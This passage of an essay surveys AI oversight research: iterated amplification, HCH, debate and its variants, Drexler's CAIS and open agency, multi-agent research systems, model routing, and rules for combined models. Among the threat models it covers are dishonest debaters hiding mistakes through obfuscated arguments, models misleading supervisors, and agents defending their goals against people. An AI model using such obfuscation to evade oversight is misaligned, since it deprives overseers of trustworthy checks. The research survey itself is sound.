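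Saving time often took many more tokens. On jobs with many dependencies, teams with assigned tasks used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in application development, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as teams grew beyond that. A smaller team may therefore finish the job with fewer tokens in total, even though each agent uses more.

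Mieczkowski and colleagues wrote the list of tasks and the dependencies between them, so the agents only had to decide who did what. On most real projects, a team would first have to discover those dependencies.

### Why separate calls can be more accurate

Splitting a prompt that contains several unrelated tasks can also improve a single model's accuracy. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in each of three separate attempts. They then put three to 20 of these questions into one prompt without changing their wording.

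Claude Opus 5's score fell by about seven percentage points when a prompt contained ten difficult science questions. Models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 lost the most. The losses were larger than the models' error rates on questions asked separately would predict. Nearly all the answers stayed well within the models' length limits, so running out of space did not explain the losses. The only question sets that showed no loss were two that needed very little reasoning.

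The likely cause is that models reason less about each question when they have more questions to answer. With k questions in the prompt, the amount of reasoning per question shrank roughly in proportion to

k^(−0.54),

taking the median over the models and datasets. For ten questions, this is about 29% of the usual amount. Easy questions could tolerate the reduction because the models normally reasoned about them for longer than necessary. Questions that needed long reasoning suffered most. In additional tests, Li and colleagues cut the reasoning short by force, and again the questions that needed the most reasoning lost the most accuracy.

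Asking ten questions in separate calls restores the full amount of reasoning for each, but uses about three and a half times as many reasoning tokens as one call with all ten. Li and colleagues measured which questions became unreliable when grouped with others, then put those into small groups and the rest into large ones. This used 43% fewer tokens on average than separate calls, without losing accuracy.

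Decomposition can therefore improve results even if every piece is handled by the same model, with no special knowledge. A new call can give a neglected subtask more attention and, as with Qwen3.8-27B's ledger, stop the model from reasoning in circles. A frontier model can benefit from decomposition in both ways too, so comparing a team with a frontier model in a single call can make the team look stronger than it is.

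### The test that is still missing

None of these experiments combines all four controls on problems that the weaker models cannot solve in any number of single calls. To run such a test, researchers would first find those problems by having the weaker models attempt each candidate many times. The weaker models would then write their own decompositions, and the frontier model would get the same program, the same test results and the same number of tokens. The researchers would also report total computation, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

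Average scores cannot replace this test. If a model's score rises from 67% to 92%, it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, or it may have solved problems it could not solve before. Voting and checking can produce the first kind of improvement, but only the second would show that a team has an ability its members lack.

The choice of tasks also favours splitting. Programming contests and office policies have complete written instructions and checkable answers, and the million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment also had a known strategy. A long research project may lack all three, and its most important step may be noticing that the original plan was wrong. In the ledger experiment, each worker received the notes and the current solution, so a wrong early idea could mislead every later worker. Gao and colleagues suggest giving some workers only the original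 problem, but they did not test this.

Experiments of this kind measure what a team can do after its members have been trained, not how much those members relied on larger models during training. Three of the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues tested, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, learned from larger Qwen3 models through distillation. A team of such models could run without a larger model, but its developers would have needed one to train it.

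## Overseeing a hard task by splitting it into small ones

In most of the experiments so far, a person or a program could check the final answer, but some work is too long or difficult for that. A language model might draft a 300-page contract in which one misplaced comma could cost millions, and no company can pay lawyers to read every draft the model produces in training. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Several proposals have people judge only small parts of the work, which requires finding a way to split the work into parts a person can judge.

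### Amplifying a person

Ought introduces factored cognition with a thought experiment. Suppose someone has 15 minutes to answer a question about a field of physics they have never heard of. Alone, they would barely learn the vocabulary. Now suppose they can delegate 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer appears immediately. If every copy can call on 100 more, 10,101 people work on the question for a total of about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, although nobody spends more than 15 minutes or knows the whole problem.

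Ought also tried the idea in practice with an experiment called Relay Programming, in which participants worked together on mathematical programming puzzles. A January 2020 report covers experiments on judging arguments about film reviews one step at a time.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the thought experiment into a training method called iterated amplification. A human expert, H, works with several copies of an AI assistant, X. Training repeats four steps:

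1. H receives a question, puts a series of subquestions to copies of X and combines their answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, so that H does not have to take part every time.
3. The imitator and the copies of X answer many more questions together.
4. X trains on these questions and answers until it can give similar answers alone.

The improved X then replaces the old copies. At first X answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions H can answer without help. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human who answers questions with access to a model M. The simplest form of the method repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

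One of the paper's test tasks is to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated k times. To find its position after 16 shuffles, H asks X where it is after eight, then asks again starting from that position. H can look up the effect of a single shuffle and so can handle two or three alone. Once X has learned those, H and X together can handle four to seven, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

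X learned this and four other tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. The method used about twice as much computation per question. But it consulted H only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

In these experiments, H was a program with a correct decomposition built in. The results show that a network can learn from a decomposition, but not that people can supply one for interesting real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

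Mistakes can also build up from level to level, because each answer depends on several easier ones. Suppose X gets 99% of the two- and three-shuffle questions right, and each harder question needs two independent answers from the level below. Even if training added no further mistakes, accuracy would fall to about 85% at 32 shuffles.

After training, X works alone. The decomposition only produced training data, and X may have learned to solve the task in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, since solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But amplification splits only the supervision of the task. The capability to do it is again in one model, and the readable steps that the team produced are no longer there to inspect.

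### A tree of people

If amplification went on forever and X imitated the team perfectly, X would answer like an idealised tree of people called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". In this tree, a person answers a question with the help of other people, who can each consult others, and so on. The tree makes progress only if each person either answers the question or asks something easier, because people who passed it on unchanged would wait forever for an answer.

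A tree with ten branches at each of eight levels has 100 million people at the bottom and about 111 million in total. If each person worked for one hour, and everyone on a level worked at the same time, the tree would finish in about nine hours and use about 55,000 years of full-time work.

The tree's abilities also depend on what its members can send one another. In weak HCH, they exchange messages short enough for a person to read in full. In strong HCH, a message can also contain pointers, which are links to stored text. That text can be any length and may contain more links, so a person can pass on more than anyone could read, and the next person opens only the parts they need.

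### Debate follows one path

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest between two AI models instead of a tree. Both models see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both models train to win.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that there is an express service. The judge never hears about the beaches or the average temperatures, because the debaters raise only the points that could still change the result. An analysis with ten options at each of eight steps has 100 million endpoints, but a debate follows one path through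 it in eight statements.

The same method can check a very long calculation. Suppose Alice claims there are 50,847,534 prime numbers below a billion. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After about 30 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

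Bob can do this only if he knows which half is wrong, so he needs the correct counts himself. Debate saves the judge's time but leaves the hard work to the debaters, so it does not replace a strong model with weaker ones. It can let someone weaker supervise a strong model if an equally strong model argues against it and if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether lying is harder.

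"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture, recognised 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, two players who could see the whole picture each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

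The liar did much better when it didn't have to name a digit in advance, and the honest player won only 74.4% of those six-pixel games. The players also could not lie about the pixels, whereas a debater who uses language can make any false statement. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about debates in words.

### What perfect play could settle

To study the theoretical limits of such methods, theorists replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in P. If a model can propose solutions for the judge to check, together they can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A debate with polynomially many turns extends this to PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

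The proof relies on the fact that every PSPACE problem can be written as a game in which Alice and Bob take turns, with Alice moving first, and a judge then accepts or rejects the result. The answer to the problem is yes if Alice can get the judge to accept however Bob plays, and no otherwise. If both players play perfectly, the outcome of the game therefore gives the correct answer.

In his 2020 post *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Evan Hubinger compared debate with other proposals. The table gives a lower bound on the complexity class each method can reach.

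| Method | Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a person | P | solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | solvable with polynomial memory |
| Amplification with weak HCH | EXP | solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | solutions checkable in exponential time |
| Amplification with strong HCH | R | solvable by some program that always finishes |

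The proof for weak HCH shows how little these classes reveal about real systems. Take a computation with 2^100 steps. Each step's number fits into 100 bits, so a person can ask what state the machine is in after any given step. To answer, another person asks about the machine's state and the nearby symbols one step earlier, and applies a simple rule. Each question is short and easy, but the chain of questions goes back 2^100 steps, so no real tree could finish. The theorem instead assumes a perfectly trained model whose answers are already consistent at every step. It shows which answers a person could trust from such a model, but not how to train one.

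Another result concerns how much the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for essentially every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. For a problem that a circuit with s gates can solve, the number is at most

log₂ s + 3.

Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, output and two inputs, which come to 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

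The theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes that everyone already knows the circuit, but nobody has a circuit that decides whether a contract is fair.

### Honest debaters with limited time

If telling the truth takes far more computation than lying, honest debaters will lose in practice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side wins without needing much more computation than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. These debates treat human judgement as a black box, a source of answers that nobody can reduce to a formula.

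One model writes out a complete argument, a second model points to a faulty step, and a person judges that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For a contract, the person would read a fixed number of sentences, whether it has ten pages or 1,000. Once the models are in use, no human takes part, and the system accepts an answer unless the second model objects.

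The main drawback is that the models must write out an argument complete enough for careful people to check all of it, even though a person reads almost none of it. If a model reaches a correct answer through an intuition that it cannot spell out, this method cannot confirm the answer.

Debaters could save this effort by expanding only the parts of an argument that they dispute, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. But in 2020 Beth Barnes identified a serious weakness in such debates, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard subquestions and hides a mistake among them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that this strategy emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

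Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes and Alice claims that x is itself prime. Bob can run a fast test that shows she is almost certainly wrong, but no known method could find the factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which. If Bob has to guess a range in each of eight rounds, with Alice dividing his chosen range into ten again each time, his chance of ending up in a range that contains a factor is one in 100 million. Debate takes less work because it follows a single path, but here that also makes it very unlikely to expose Alice's false claim.

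In prover-estimator debate, one model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimated probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. The prover earns a reward for exposing errors in the estimates.

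In the example with the factors, the estimator gives each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats the tactic, the next estimate is off by about one point. The prover therefore gets almost no reward from a mistake that neither side can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low with computation comparable to the prover's.

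An honest prover can be sure of a reward only if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, if two-thirds of all studies show that a drug works, about a sixth of all studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared. In this case ρ = 4. If an argument has q steps and a single mistake ruins it, then ρ = q. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability.

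Long chains of reasoning do badly under these rules. With d levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only

1 / ρ^(d+1).

Repeatedly halving a million-step calculation takes 20 levels with ρ = 2, so the guaranteed reward is about one two-millionth. A dishonest prover earns clearly less than that only if the estimator's errors are equally small. The computation in the proof grows with the square of the precision required, so it would take trillions of operations, far more than redoing the calculation.

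The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level. With ten subclaims, the work includes a factor of about a billion. The method therefore saves work only if each claim has few subclaims and the conclusion still depends little on any one of them. The protocol also loses correct answers because it rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments. This is necessary because it cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable.

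### One model and a few spot checks

Debate also requires two models of equal ability, at least one of which has an incentive to tell the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one untrusted model is enough in some cases, such as when the computation is robust. A robust computation gives the same result even if a small fraction of the human judgements in it are wrong.

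A person can then check a random sample of the judgements. If at least 1% of them are wrong, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, whether the computation used 10,000 judgements or ten million. The model also has to prove that it computed everything else correctly, using methods adapted from cryptography. The most efficient version needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of wrong judgements the result can tolerate. That version assumes that the model cannot break the cryptography.

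No method of this kind works for every computation. If the result depends on each individual judgement, the person has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and using the majority's answer. As with votes among models, this helps less if the people make the same mistakes.

Stability and robustness both favour conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. They exclude tasks like the million-move Towers of Hanoi, where one wrong answer ruins the result. A program can check every Hanoi move without human judgement, but it can't do the same for a legal argument with 50 essential steps, each a matter of opinion.

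### Tests with language models

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, carried out an early test of factored cognition with GPT-3. In one task, the model evaluated nested arithmetic expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) · 7) · 6, either directly or by writing out each step. In another, it evaluated functions defined in terms of other functions, using separate calls to list the function values it needed and later combine them.

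| Task | Depth | Direct answer | Split into steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested expressions | 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% |
| Nested expressions | 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% |
| Nested expressions | 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Branching functions | 1 | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| Branching functions | 2 | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Branching functions | 3 | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Splitting helped at every depth, but mistakes still ruined most of the longer calculations. Branching made this worse because each function called the previous one more than once, so the number of subquestions grew exponentially. Adding blank tokens in place of written steps did not help.

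On math word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored at most 22.5%, barely better than guessing. EleutherAI suspects that the worked solutions in the prompt left out the hardest part, which was deciding what to calculate.

Models have improved a lot since then, but it still matters where the decomposition comes from. In the SCOPE experiment, a frontier model wrote the narrow questions that helped the small model. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini split up multiplication problems by themselves, but those problems have well-known decompositions.

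These experiments measured accuracy on tasks with known answers. Oversight also has to work when a model is trying to mislead its supervisors, which none of the experiments tested.

### Too many steps in a row

Sceptics doubt that small steps can add up to the hardest kinds of thinking. One objection is about serial depth, because a tree with eight levels seems unable to handle a task that needs a million steps in a row.

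Amplification can partly handle tasks that human teams find hard to share because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, each copy of X can start when the previous one has finished. The only drawback is that this takes longer.

Checking a long calculation can also take far fewer steps than doing it. If Alice and Bob keep halving the calculation, as they did with the primes, 20 rounds narrow a million steps down to one, which the judge can check.

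This trick works only if each step has one correct result. In a simulation that involves chance, such as a weather forecast, a dishonest debater could choose the outcome of every random event so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very unlikely. Irving and colleagues left open how a practical debate could deal with this.

### Context that does not fit in a message

Another objection is that some insights cannot be found within any single small step. A person who studies a subject for months builds up a large body of connected knowledge, and a new idea may come from noticing that two distant parts of it fit together. In a tree of consultations, no worker spends long enough on the problem for this to happen. An engineer who knows that a design failed last month will speak up when a colleague proposes it again, but a worker in the tree who learned about the failure has already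 reported an answer and is no longer there to object.

Longer messages and stored notes reduce the problem. One worker could spend an hour on a task and write down everything they learned for the next worker, and the pointers in strong HCH would let the notes grow without limit. But each new worker has to spend time reading the notes, and somebody has to know which ones matter.

Another reply is that X, unlike the people in the tree, keeps what it learns. Its parameters can store connections that no single message contained, and it can use them all at once. This may restore some of the lost capability. But people then have to trust a model whose reasoning they cannot follow.

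People can oversee a task split into small steps only if each step means something to the person who checks it. If a huge crowd worked through a frontier model's arithmetic by hand, every multiplication would be easy to check, but no one would understand the model's reasoning or notice if its output was deceptive.

### Who finds the decomposition

The remaining objection is that finding the right way to split a problem can be the hardest part of solving it. People often discover how to divide a task only after working on it for a long time. A company can easily divide the work of building an app among different teams, but only because many companies have built apps before.

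Christiano and colleagues reply that the first decomposition need not be good. If ten copies of X do even 10% better than one, X can learn from their answers, and the next round starts from a better assistant. They also point out that human organisations often achieve far more than individuals. But organisations rely on employees who keep their knowledge for years and can talk to one another whenever a plan changes. The small gains also have to continue from round to round, and they will stop if the next improvement needs an idea that none of the available subquestions leads to.

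Debate relies less on people's ability to divide a problem, because the debaters decide which points to raise. Irving and colleagues argue that it could therefore work even when no human could find the right subquestions. But the debaters must then be strong enough to find those subquestions themselves, which is the hardest part of the task. Even if they are, a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, choosing a decomposition that hides its mistake from both sides.

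## Building from narrow services instead of one general model

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) splits the whole range of work that AI might do, whereas amplification and debate split one question at a time. K. Eric Drexler set out the idea in a technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that many specialised services could together do everything people expect from a single superhuman AI, so nobody would need to build one.

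### Services with fixed limits

A service does a limited task with limited time and computation. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system benefits from knowing a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, and its knowledge can be as broad as a frontier model's, but it uses that knowledge only to turn one text into another.

General ability comes from a further service that develops new services. It finds out what clients want, builds and tests a system, and improves it with data from its use. A finished service does not change itself. For example, a manufacturer of self-driving cars collects driving data from the whole fleet, trains the software centrally and can test each update before release.

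Drexler also sketches a service for engineering design. One component discusses the project with the client, another turns the client's wishes into a technical specification, and a third proposes designs and simulates them. Other systems screen the results and compare them with competing designs before anyone builds anything.

He expects such services to be safer than a general agent with long-term goals. Developers optimise a service for quality and efficiency, which discourages effort on anything outside its task. A translation system, for example, gains nothing from acquiring money or resisting shutdown. Developers can also test each component separately, limit the information it receives and keeps, and have independently developed systems look for flaws in one another's proposals.

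### Separating plans from actions

In a later essay, Drexler adapted the idea to language models and called it "open agency". A person states a goal, and several models propose different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Separate agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors check the results and suggest changes.

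| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | inside the agent, which may defend them | supplied by people as prompts |
| Plans | possibly hidden or unreadable | written out and compared by critics |
| Actions | all performed by the agent | limited tasks for separate agents |
| Control | people face one powerful system | people and monitors revise the plan along the way |

Drexler intends this for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. He thinks a single agent may be efficient and harmless for driving a car.

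The essay points out that splitting work into roles does not require splitting up capability, because a very large model can fill any or all of the roles. Open agency therefore does not require weaker models, and its planner can be a frontier model. It divides authority, so that the system that makes a plan cannot also approve it and carry it out.

That protection depends on the critics noticing what the planner gets wrong or hides. Capable models tend to make similar errors even when they come from different developers, so critics may miss the planner's mistakes. Copies of the planner would probably be even worse critics.

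### Tasks that resist division

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed CAIS with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

Ngo uses his own critique as an example of a task that does not divide easily. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, reading and general background knowledge, and this impression kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay.

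Ngo accepts that a superhuman AI might have separate parts, but he doubts that people could define the parts and their connections as well as unrestricted training could. One of Drexler's own examples, a mixture-of-experts network for translation, supports this doubt. Its thousands of small experts came to specialise in different features of language during training, without anyone choosing their specialities. The network shows that dividing the work is efficient, but not that it is efficient when people specify each part.

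Human organisations are better evidence for CAIS. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers who know little about one another's fields, and together they do what none of them could do alone. Drexler argues that this works because most of the knowledge in each field has little to do with the others, so specialists can learn and work in parallel. This is consistent with the theorems on communication, in which splitting a task adds little overhead when little information has to pass between the pieces.

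A person or an AI must still combine the services for each new task. Ngo suspects that an AI doing this would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning and the ability to monitor complex plans throughout. It would resemble the general agent that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary. He expects Drexler would divide this overseer into services as well, which again raises the question of whether the divided version could compete.

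### The cost of building many systems

Even if a set of services could match one general system, the general system might be much easier to build. Ngo pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If services also need similar faculties, building those faculties once is more efficient than building them again for each service. Drexler acknowledged the worry about development costs, but replied that engineers already make complex products by combining components, and that no one had explained how to train a single system on every kind of task.

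Developers have since learned to train one system for a very wide range of tasks. OpenAI published GPT-2, an early general language model, a month after Drexler's report. Today a company can train one model on a huge collection of text and adapt it to translation, programming or medical questions, sometimes with only a prompt. The model uses the same knowledge of grammar, arithmetic and everyday life for all these tasks, whereas separate models would each have to learn it.

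This weakens the economic case for training narrow models from scratch. It matters less for Drexler's safety argument, which concerns the limits on a task and not the size of the model that performs it. But, as the first half of Ngo's dilemma points out, a general model working as a translator still has all its other abilities, and only its instructions, further training and permissions keep it to the task.

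### Why users hand over control

CAIS also requires people to keep their services limited. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that they will not. The essay distinguishes tool AIs, which only provide information and leave a person to decide what to do with it, from agent AIs, which act on their own.

Part of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each financial trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the trading speed. The better the AI becomes, the more its user gains by removing the person. Gwern gives the example of chess contests in which humans and computers played together as teams. The humans once improved the play by choosing among the computer's suggestions, but from about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

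Gwern also argues that agents will be better at learning. An AI that can choose its next experiment, select useful training data or decide how long to think can learn more from the same effort. For example, a medical trial that can stop once the result is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. An agent that has learned when acting does not help can also do anything a tool can, because it can choose to only give advice.

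Drexler agrees that speed will favour AI control of trading and missile defence. But in strategic decisions, he thinks, quality matters more than speed and leaders have time to consider alternatives. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a list of excellent options, so a leader gives up little by choosing from the list.

Ngo replies that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on the AI's advice. The company might then merge its AI services into one system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that such a system would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

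How much a system loses by keeping a person in charge depends mostly on how often it has to wait for approval. A board that approves a strategy once a year hardly slows a company down, but an agent would lose most of its value if a programmer had to approve each of its several hundred steps. Gwern's argument is therefore strong for small steps within a task, while Drexler's is more plausible for the choice of tasks. However, Drexler did not expect good incentives to be enough. He thought people would probably build general agents unless someone prevented it, and he hoped advanced services would come first and help control them.

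### What companies have deployed

Much as Drexler predicted, most AI products now give models specific tasks and connect them to search engines, databases and other software. His prediction of many specialised systems has held up less well, because a few general models fill most of the roles. Many products are also agents that act on their own within a task.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a commercial system in unusual detail. A lead agent plans the research and assigns subtasks to several subagents, which search the web in parallel, each with its own context. The lead agent then writes the answer from their findings. In the tested version, the lead agent was Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and the subagents were the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.

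On Anthropic's internal test, this team scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. This is a relative gain, so if the test was scored out of 100, the single agent must have scored below 53, since a 90.2% gain on 53 would exceed 100.

One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* counts 65 such companies, so the task consists of at least 65 independent searches, which makes it very well suited to a team of agents.

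The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while Anthropic's single agents used about four times as many. The team therefore needed nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent to get its advantage. On a separate web research test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic concludes that such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. Splitting the work still matters, because a single agent's context would fill up before it could use so many tokens well.

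Anthropic also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. It considered most programming tasks less suitable for teams than research because fewer parts of them can be done in parallel, which agrees with the controlled tests of teams. The strongest model planned the work and wrote the answer, so Anthropic's result does not show that weaker models can replace it.

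### What routing saves

A router sends easy work to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, explains why this appeals to companies. At every step, an agent sends the model its instructions, its tool descriptions and the conversation so far, and companies pay mostly for the model to process this material again. Mane cites an estimate by Vantage, a company that tracks computing costs, that input accounts for about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session. He recommends asking which model needs to process each step instead of which model is best.

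Companies report widely varying savings, and many of the figures are advertising. Ramp, a financial software company, says its router cuts the cost of running models by 40% on average. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a more specific experiment on a set of banking tasks. The experiment adapted the instructions to each model's typical failures, and one version sent difficult situations to a larger model. The reported costs exclude the developers' time, and the method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

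The main weakness of routing is that it depends on detecting the small model's failures. Suppose a small model costs 5% as much as a large one and gets 80% of tasks right, while the large model gets all of them right. If the small model tries every task first and the router detects every failure, 20% of tasks go to the large model and the average cost is 25% of the large model's. If the router misses half the failures, the average cost falls to 15%, but only because it leaves one answer in ten wrong.

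Fronset's *When to Escalate From the Small Model* (2026) reports that on one classification task in a commercial benchmark, Qwen 3.7 Plus failed mostly by giving answers that were too short, which a program can detect. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 failed mostly by choosing the wrong category, which may pass unnoticed.

The quality of small models also varied from task to task. Claude Haiku 5.5 tied with the larger Claude Opus 5.5 at matching descriptions to categories. GLM-5.3 scored 8.65 out of 10 at choosing authoritative sources, and its smaller Flash version scored 8.11. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the only model tested that reached the required score of 8.0 for writing promotional messages, so none of the others could replace it if it failed.

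### Do combinations always win?

The AI researcher Andrew Trask claimed in June 2026 that combinations of models always win. In one sense this is almost trivially true, because a combination can include the best available model and send every task to it. An ideal combination therefore never does worse than its best member. Real combinations often do better than their best member, as Anthropic's research team did.

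However, a combination has to select the right member's answer, and many fail to, as the majority vote on Colombian law did. Combinations that outperform the single model have often used many more tokens. The claim is therefore much better supported as advice to try a combination than as a general rule about what combinations can do.

It also provides little evidence about teams made only of weaker models. AI's most important mathematical results of 2026, such as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, came from the most advanced models at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies may have used many copies, but each was a frontier model. The best results from teams of weaker models, such as matching Claude Fable 5 on programming contests, came on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers.

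### Rules for one model at a time

If weaker models can combine into a strong system, testing each model separately does not show the upper limit of what the system can do. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have different skills and tools but are not generally intelligent individually. AGI usually means an AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people.

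Suppose one agent can search for company filings, another can extract figures from them, and a third can write and run programs. A coordinator that calls on all three can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. As agents with new skills join the network, it can do more kinds of tasks, even if no developer releases a more capable model or decides to build a general one.

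Many rules nevertheless apply to individual models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A hundred different models trained with 10^24 operations each would all fall below this threshold, even though their combined training would use ten times the threshold amount.

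A model can also stay below the threshold and become much more capable with a good program around it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 27 billion parameters would cross the threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens. Qwen3.8-27B, which matched Fable 5 with the help of a ledger, may well be below it. The ledger and the extra tokens used at inference added no training computation.

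The Act does not rely only on its training computation threshold. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the criteria include the tools the model can use. The Act also has separate rules for complete AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring. Training computation remains a useful first filter as long as the most capable models also take the most computation to train. But it measures only the computation used to train one model, so it cannot serve as an upper limit on what a team of models can do.

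Testing every combination of models is unrealistic. A thousand models form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and each group can work together in many ways. The DeepMind researchers instead propose controlled markets in which agents buy and sell services. Agents would have verifiable identities and reputations, and the market would record their dealings and could automatically stop dangerous activity. This could help with agents that meet on public platforms, but it would do less about a team of agents that a company runs privately on its own computers.

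### Many minds or better minds

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a distinction that helps explain how much a patchwork of narrow services could achieve. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many fields. A quality superintelligence is a single mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter. Bostrom expects the collective kind to be best at problems that divide easily into parts, which different members can solve in parallel and check independently.

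The patchwork argument is more convincing for the collective kind. Adding an agent with a new skill makes the network more versatile, and adding copies lets it handle more work. Neither gives the network an insight that none of its members could reach alone, and no experiment has yet cleanly shown a team of language models producing one.

A collective system could still be powerful enough to need oversight. It might run thousands of businesses or laboratories at once without producing any idea that would surprise an expert, so a regulator who looked only for unusually intelligent models could miss it.

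### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Services that are harmless individually can cause harm together, as navigation apps show. Gwern notes that these apps only give advice, but so many drivers follow it that the apps can change traffic. Critics have accused them of making traffic worse.

Suppose 4,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers divide evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then opens a very short link that lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. An app that finds the fastest route for each driver will send everyone that way. Each narrow road then takes 40 minutes, so the trip takes 80.

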